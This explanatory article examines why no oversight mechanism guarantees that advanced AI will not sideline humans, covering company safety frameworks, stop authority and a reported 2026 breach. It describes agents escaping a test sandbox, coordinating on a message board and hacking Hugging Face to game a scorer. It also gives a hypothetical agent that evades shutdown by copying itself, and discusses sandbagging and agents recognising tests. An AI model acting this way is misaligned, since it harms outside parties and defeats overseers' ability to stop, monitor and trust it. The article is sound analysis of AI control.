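# Why no existing oversight mechanism guarantees that advanced AI will not replace or sideline humans

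## What a guarantee against replacement would require

No scientific guarantee exists that AI agents will obey their instructions, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists and other experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that cases of agents violating instructions are already accumulating. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said more broadly in the accompanying press release (United Nations, 2026) that there is currently no scientific guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. The panel describes its report as a broad consensus that members need not endorse in every detail, and its mandate excludes military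 AI.

Companies, governments and international bodies have built many arrangements for keeping AI in check, including developers' safety policies, outside testing of models, and laws. Campaigners also press for bans and treaties. Here, "oversight mechanism" means any arrangement, including all of these, by which people check, limit or stop the development or use of AI. Whether any such mechanism can guarantee that AI will not replace or sideline humans depends a good deal on what "guarantee", "control" and "replace" mean, and people who argue about this often use the words differently.

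### AI agents and the companies that build them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools and with little supervision. For example, a system that finds a flight, pays for it with the customer's card and rebooks if the airline cancels is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers questions about flights is not. Agents can also write and run code, operate whole computers and direct other agents. The UN panel regards this as a sharp change for governance, because existing institutions developed around software that produces output for a person to act on.

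A few firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. By the panel's figures, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, while the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15 per cent. So private firms, most of them in two countries, make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

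An AI agent's capability is usually measured by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks it can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps the best-known series of these measurements. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that the improvement is also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable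 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Some people think this measure is misleading. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in messy, real research, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. He may well be right about today's agents. But a guarantee would have to hold for later generations of systems too, and a dispute over how to measure today's doesn't make later ones easier to vouch for.

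### Sudden loss of control and gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose their place in two different ways. One is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For example, a company might give an agent full access to its servers and tell it to keep a service online. If an engineer decided to switch the agent off, it could read her messages, copy itself to a rented machine and change the passwords before she acted. The agent would not need malice to do this, only a task that shutdown would interrupt. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This example is hypothetical, but the UN panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Those experiments show that the behaviour is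 possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether an agent could keep it up against people who were trying to stop it.

The other way is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work through which people exert it. This can happen even if every AI agent does exactly what its owner asks. For example, a government might get most of its revenue from taxes on wages while firms in the country hand one department after another to AI, each for sound commercial reasons. The panel cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60 per cent towards zero, once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. Citizens of that country could still vote, but their strikes would have no effect and the treasury would no longer depend on their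 earnings. This is one of many scenarios, and the panel also cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years.

Most published definitions of loss of control concern only the first danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collected a number of them and found that writers usually mean a failure to constrain the AI system itself. The paper instead defines control from the human side, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper accepts a drawback of this wider definition, which is that loss of control becomes something that has existed for a long time and comes in degrees, so the term is less useful for marking when an emergency begins. Keeping two separate terms avoids this problem.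 A minority of thinkers consider replacement by AI successors acceptable or even welcome, and they see no need for a guarantee against it.

### Proof, bounded probability and promise

Here, a guarantee means an assurance that an outcome will not occur, backed by more than a sincere promise. The backing can be proof, evidence that bounds the outcome's probability, or the power to prevent it.

Proof is the strongest backing for a guarantee and the hardest to get. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), purely technical control of a system requires a fully specified environment, a world model that engineers can prove things about, and enough information about what the system is doing. A car's fuel injector meets these conditions. It works too fast for a human to monitor, but this is not a concern because engineers can list every situation in which its limits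 must apply. Nobody can write such a list for an agent operating on the internet. Manheim and Homewood conclude that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible when the environment changes or the range of possible actions is unbounded. They mention research that aims to supply provable world models for AI, but leave open whether anyone will ever control frontier systems robustly.

Most safety engineering relies on a bound on probability, which is weaker than a guarantee. An engineer does not claim that a part will never fail, only that the chance is below some stated figure, and several industries work to numerical targets of this sort. Suppose that an agent has the same unknown chance *p* of dangerous disobedience in every test, that the tests are independent, and that it passes all *n* of them. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5 per cent gives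 an upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore support only the claim that *p* is below 0.3 per cent. An agent that handled ten thousand tasks a day could disobey dangerously about thirty times a day and still be consistent with that result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million clean tests.

Even this calculation assumes that an agent behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results in them. The ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, invalidates the calculation because a clean run by a model that has recognised the test does not count towards *n*.

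That leaves promises, and the field has many. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code requiring its models never to resist correction or shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this the right rule for the machine, then asks who controls the off switch and who decides to use it. The rule also establishes only what Microsoft wants its models to do, not whether they will do it. *Who Can Say No?* likewise argues that when a company says someone has the power to halt a system, this is only a claim if the company has never used or tested that power.

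It is reasonable to ask for either a credible bound on the probability that AI will replace or sideline humans, or a power that would prevent that outcome even if everyone's estimate of the risk were wrong. Demanding proof would be a double standard, since people cross bridges every day although nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall. Engineers can bound the probability of a collapse because they know the loads, many thousands of bridges are standing, and investigators have found out why some fell. No comparable record exists for the loss of control of systems more capable than any yet built, and it would not be sensible to wait for one. The panel describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which they need evidence to make good decisions but may have missed the moment for deciding by the time they have it.

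### Control, oversight and the power to say no

Whether such a power exists depends on a distinction that laws and company policies often blur. Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for operational measures that people put in place before or during a system's operation in order to prevent failure: a hard limit in the software, a sealed test environment, a person whose approval the system must await. "Oversight", in their usage, covers what people do after the event or at the level of management and policy, where they detect failures, correct them, or give others a reason to avoid them. (They call the two together "supervision", and an "oversight mechanism" in the broad sense defined above may contain either or both.)

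A bank exercises control when it blocks a suspicious payment, and oversight when it discovers a fraud the next morning and reverses the transfer. The customer may hardly notice the difference, because the money can be returned. Liability rules and accident reports also count as oversight, since they make the next failure less likely but do not undo one that has already happened. Manheim and Homewood even classify red-teaming as oversight, although testers attack the system before its release, because finding a flaw prevents nothing until somebody uses a control to fix it. They conclude that passive methods, which work through review and incentives afterwards, may meet a manager's responsibilities but are insufficient for preventing loss of control of an AI system. That seems right, because humans can correct a failure afterwards only if they still have the means to do so, and in a true loss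 of control they have lost those means.

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control as a capacity that belongs to identifiable people and institutions. They must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome", and they must answer for it if they fail to. The paper distinguishes technical from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should.

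The power to intervene and the decision to use it are each useless without the other. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about it for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The engineer whose agent copied itself to a rented machine had the opposite problem. She had every right to switch it off, but she couldn't once it was running where she could not reach it. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in the conclusion that decisions need more review, but their definition does not depend on it.

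### The four tests

These definitions lead to four questions to ask of any oversight mechanism. The questions are this reference's own, and none of the works above sets them out in this form.

1. Does the mechanism cover the risk?
2. Can the people who run it see the risk?
3. Can they stop it?
4. Will it still work as AI improves and rivals refuse to comply?

A guarantee must also be tested for coverage, because there are two dangers and a rule that addresses one may not address the other. A rule about training runs may bind the right companies to address loss of control, yet have no bearing on whether a ministry hands its casework to software. There can also be a less obvious gap in coverage when a law applies to the sale of a model but the danger arises while the developer is still using it in-house.

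The next requirement is detection, which is where every definition above begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues start with it, Chin and colleagues build control from a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. It also matters who has access to the evidence. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anyone outside the two organizations must therefore rely on METR's account of that evidence.

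The third test is control in both senses that *Who Can Say No?* distinguishes. Someone must have the authority to halt training, release or a running system, and the technical means to make the halt work in time. An evaluator's power to publish a warning is not enough.

The last test is needed because a guarantee must hold in the future. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who could take the wheel. If the car carries only children, that safeguard is gone, even though nobody has altered the car. AI, unlike the car in this example, changes quickly, and its developers compete. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and that the same is true of countries.

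A stock-exchange trading halt is a simple test case. In 1988, after the crash of the previous October, the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule that stops trading when prices fall past a level fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* lists the trading halt among fifty older devices for saying no, and notes that its chief merit is that people wrote the rule when they were calm.

The halt covers only a sudden fall. A market that slipped by 1 per cent a day for sixty trading days would lose about 45 per cent of its value without ever triggering a rule meant for a crash within a single day. The exchange can easily detect a sudden fall, because the price is public and the exchange computes it from moment to moment, so no trader can hide it. The exchange can stop trading just as easily, because every order must pass through its own system, which executes none while closed, and cleverer traders cannot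 change that. But if another exchange went on dealing in the same shares, sellers would move there, so the halt would hold only where some authority made every venue observe it.

So the halt passes two tests outright, passes one for sudden falls only, and passes the last on a condition that a national regulator can meet. Even then, it guarantees only that trading will stop for a while, and prices may resume their fall when trading restarts.

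Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that such comparisons have limits. The older devices they cite dealt with things that moved more slowly than frontier AI and stayed within one country's borders, where people could describe the risks in advance and mostly undo the damage. The biggest difference may be in what can be monitored. An exchange can base its rule on a price. The UN panel finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI agents into a measurable requirement that states when people should intervene and what they must be able to reverse.

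## The safety policies AI companies set for themselves

The nearest thing to such a requirement is a safety framework, which a company writes and publishes for itself. It ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. Some governments now require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the companies still write their own.

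### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A framework works in five steps. The company names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe. It sets a capability threshold, the level at which extra safeguards or a halt are supposed to apply. It tests its models against the threshold and applies the matching safeguards if a model reaches it. Then someone decides whether the model can be trained further or released.

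The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) listed autonomous replication as a dangerous ability, in which a model gathers resources, perhaps by fraud, and survives in the real world while avoiding shutdown. Testers would give the model simpler tasks of the same sort, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger a warning. Anthropic set this threshold low so that the warning would come before a model became dangerous.

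Anthropic planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the alarm and the danger. A model that fell just short of the alarm at one check could therefore be scaled up fourfold before the next and still be inside the margin.

If the safeguards were ready when an alarm went off, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If not, it would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If the model really was close to the danger threshold, training had to stay paused until the safeguards existed. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and senior staff would consider deleting them.

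This was a stop rule like the stock exchange's trading halt, but the measurement that triggers it was a weak point. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. According to the review, the company had finished one round of tests three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair for the models of the time. But in response it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and it stopped requiring a fixed margin because its methods could not predict one with any confidence. It also changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but does not by itself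 trigger stronger safeguards.

The other two companies use different names for similar steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version applies them to weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment.

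A safety framework can cover only the capabilities a company chooses to include, and companies choose differently. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google added manipulation to its own list. OpenAI also moved two capabilities that bear directly on loss of control, autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), into a research category for risks that it does not yet know how to measure well.

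The policies do not cover gradual disempowerment. Anthropic's first version covered only direct damage and, in a footnote, described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope. Later versions use a wider definition of catastrophe, but none of their thresholds concerns wages, tax revenue or the share of public decisions that people still make. A company could comply fully with its framework while its customers replaced their entire workforces. This is hardly a criticism of the frameworks, since nobody designed them to prevent that, but they fail the coverage test for one of the two dangers regardless of how well they are enforced.

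### The pledge to pause and its withdrawal

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the policy's safety requirements. No competitor had made such a promise as plainly. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

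Anthropic's promise did not depend on what anyone else did. The company explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. The only stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible.

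By May 2025, Anthropic had softened its position on rivals. Less than two years earlier, it had said in a footnote that a rival's recklessness could not excuse its own. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a pause in training if security fell short, but Anthropic said in another footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

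In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved this thought into the main text and removed the unconditional pledge. Like version 3.0, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the second, more demanding column, a developer of highly capable AI should, for instance, be able to argue strongly that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will press for these industry-wide standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

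Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither duty applies in the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing anyway, and version 3.1 clarified that it is free to do so, but any company can pause without a policy.

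In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic sets public goals for safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must also assess the danger from its models in a Risk Report and explain why the benefits justify continuing. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the published version omits important information. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, Anthropic gave up some control and took on more oversight, which is a poor trade when the danger is loss of control.

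The policy counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic includes values above and below a doubling, although METR may not have measured quite the same thing. Although the threshold is stated as a number, someone still has to judge whether the company has reached it.

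In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might continue. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could take over a large part of the research that shapes its successors without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not yet replace the whole research staff.

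### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the announcement of version 3.0, and they deserve a hearing because some of them count against every framework.

Anthropic found that the thresholds in its safety policy were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

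Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model's reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it wrote that government action had moved slowly and the discussion had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which considered it "currently not possible" to stop the most capable state attackers from stealing model weights when they make the theft their top priority. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

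The ambiguity argument is the most persuasive of these as a criticism of thresholds, but it does little to justify dropping the pledge. In May 2025, when Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the line for biological weapons, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it reports that the burden was reasonable. Uncertainty therefore made the old rule stricter. The rule became unworkable when it required a safeguard that nobody knew how to build and competitors would not wait.

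Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the change to upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The 2023 exception was much narrower than that description suggests. But he is right about the power to revise, and a promise that a company can release itself from is not a guarantee, however firmly it is worded.

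Anthropic doesn't claim that its safety policy guarantees advanced AI will not replace or sideline humans. On misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommended standard but cannot guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. On AI that can automate research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

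### Why a lone pause is hard to sustain

The other companies have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer and says only that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

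OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, but the last one requires only that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's, which is easy to meet if the rival has almost none. Anthropic relies more on procedure. When the argument that its models add little to existing danger plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body the company set up to help govern it, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

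Careful people might all write clauses like these because of their incentives. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 2. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing, since it gains customers and a lead. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each instead of 3, even though neither is reckless or stupid.

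A penalty of more than one point for continuing would make pausing the better choice for a company in both columns. The penalty has to apply to both A and B, so it must come from someone with power over both.

It could also help if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and each pauses only as long as the other does. Let *δ* be the weight that a company gives to the next period relative to this one. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Breaking the agreement brings 4 once and then 2 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more. If a company can hide its cheating for *k* periods, however, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1/2. With four hidden periods, *δ* must be at least about 0.84. The agreement therefore depends on catching a secret training run quickly. It also depends on each company expecting the choice to come up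 again, and a company that expected to win the race outright might not.

Continuing alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4, for example if customers and staff would leave a company that kept going while the other paused. A joint pause would then be stable if each company were confident that the other would keep to it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help by providing some of that confidence, though it would not be enough with the payoffs in the original table.

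Managers might also come to fear their own system. If a company expects to suffer most of the damage from its model escaping, it loses by continuing, whatever its rival does. That may be why companies sometimes pause alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal testing. In August 2026, after that incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The table allows for such a pause, but suggests it will be short unless something also holds rivals back.

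Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true. It depends on whether a careful company's research and influence do more good than the harm it causes by being at the frontier and speeding everyone up. Neither the policy nor the announcement includes an estimate of either effect. Every frontier developer can also make the same argument about itself, and if all of them believe it, none will pause.

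### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight AI developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. No company scored above a D in existential safety, the area that includes plans for controlling superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability across most or all cognitive tasks).

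These grades partly reward disclosure, so a company that publishes little can score poorly whatever it does in private. The panel also gave Anthropic its C+ before version 3.0 existed, when the company still had a pledge to pause. The institute itself wants a pause, so it is not a neutral party.

The low marks for existential safety are harder to attribute to the grader, because people inside the companies have said much the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which tied for the highest grade in the index. He said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

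### The case for company rules

The companies' best defence is that nobody else could set these policies as well or as fast. They know how the models work, they see the dangerous results first, and they can rewrite a policy in weeks, while a legislature needs years. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and several of them fixed unworkable definitions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

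The frameworks have also produced safeguards. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies then built similar ones. Companies spend money on these filters even though they inconvenience customers, which suggests that the frameworks are more than public relations.

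The Astra case also shows the limit of this defence, because OpenAI was still working out the rules for its most dangerous category of model when it already had a model that likely belonged in that category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold but not the safeguards that a model past it would need. The framework's default was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified them. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that events had "added urgency" to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching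 or reaching its critical thresholds.

Companies can also loosen a rule as quickly as they can tighten one. Anthropic has done both, and the same board approved all the changes. Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests and the safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether the results are good enough, since they stand to lose customers and investors if they decide the results are inadequate. Anthropic more or less agrees, stating in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and to judge which arguments for safety are adequate.

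### Who inside each company can say no

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, currently make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any training or release that depends on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards, and must approve it only when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers, powers that Anthropic added or formalised in April 2026. The board can change the policy by a vote, and must consult the trust but does not need its consent.

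At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Google DeepMind refers such decisions to internal councils. At each company, the people with the authority to stop a model are also responsible for the company's commercial success. An Anthropic employee who thinks the policy has been broken can report it anonymously, with protection from retaliation, but cannot halt anything.

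Outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but these policies don't give them the authority to stop a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

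## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the pauses that followed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was a large group of its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment. No human had told them to attack anyone. The breach was a practical test of stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or body to halt training, deployment or a running system.

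### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents rarely gave up. They left messages for one another on an improvised message board, got onto the internet and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, looking for anything that would help them pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the board.

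Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They found that more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined in, even though the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside the task and unethical. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

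Days of hacking did not improve any agent's score, because OpenAI's version of the automated scorer did not check for cheating. Many agents already had the right answer, but they had got it by cheating and assumed that the scorer would check for this. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. The damage was therefore modest for a break-in on this scale, but little of that was due to OpenAI's oversight.

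### Who noticed, and who could act

OpenAI's published account gives these dates for what people noticed and did.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Word of the board did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
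| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
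| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

The OpenAI team first saw the behaviour around 26 May, but the company did not understand what its agents had done until 55 days after that date. The 27 June alert is the most instructive event because the monitoring tool worked, the responders traced the activity to the right test, and the people on duty could have had the run stopped but judged this unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

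OpenAI lacked institutional control in Rosenbacke and colleagues' sense, because different people had the information and the authority. One team had seen agents communicating in May, but the leaders who ran the July response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests. Agents rebuilt the board the next day.

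Nobody at OpenAI intervened while the agents were inside Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say activity fell partly because many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer.

Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, described what happened at a conference in Helsinki, as ETN reported in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was no ordinary human attacker. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety restrictions meant to hinder attackers blocked the work, so the company had to use an open model that it could adapt and run itself.

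Hugging Face could repair its own systems and warn the public, but it had no authority over the runs attacking it. OpenAI did, but didn't know it had a reason to use that authority. OpenAI's 19 July alert came from the agents' activity on its own network, not from their separate attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found one of OpenAI's internal addresses.

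OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main one. It then found another copy from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the breach. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this copy was hiding, so the delay probably reflects how hard it is for a large laboratory to keep track of its own models.

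### The incidents that came to light later

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In one case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. A power to halt a run is of no use in a case like this, because the run is over before anyone looks. The government could not begin to respond, such as by closing the portal or checking its records, until September.

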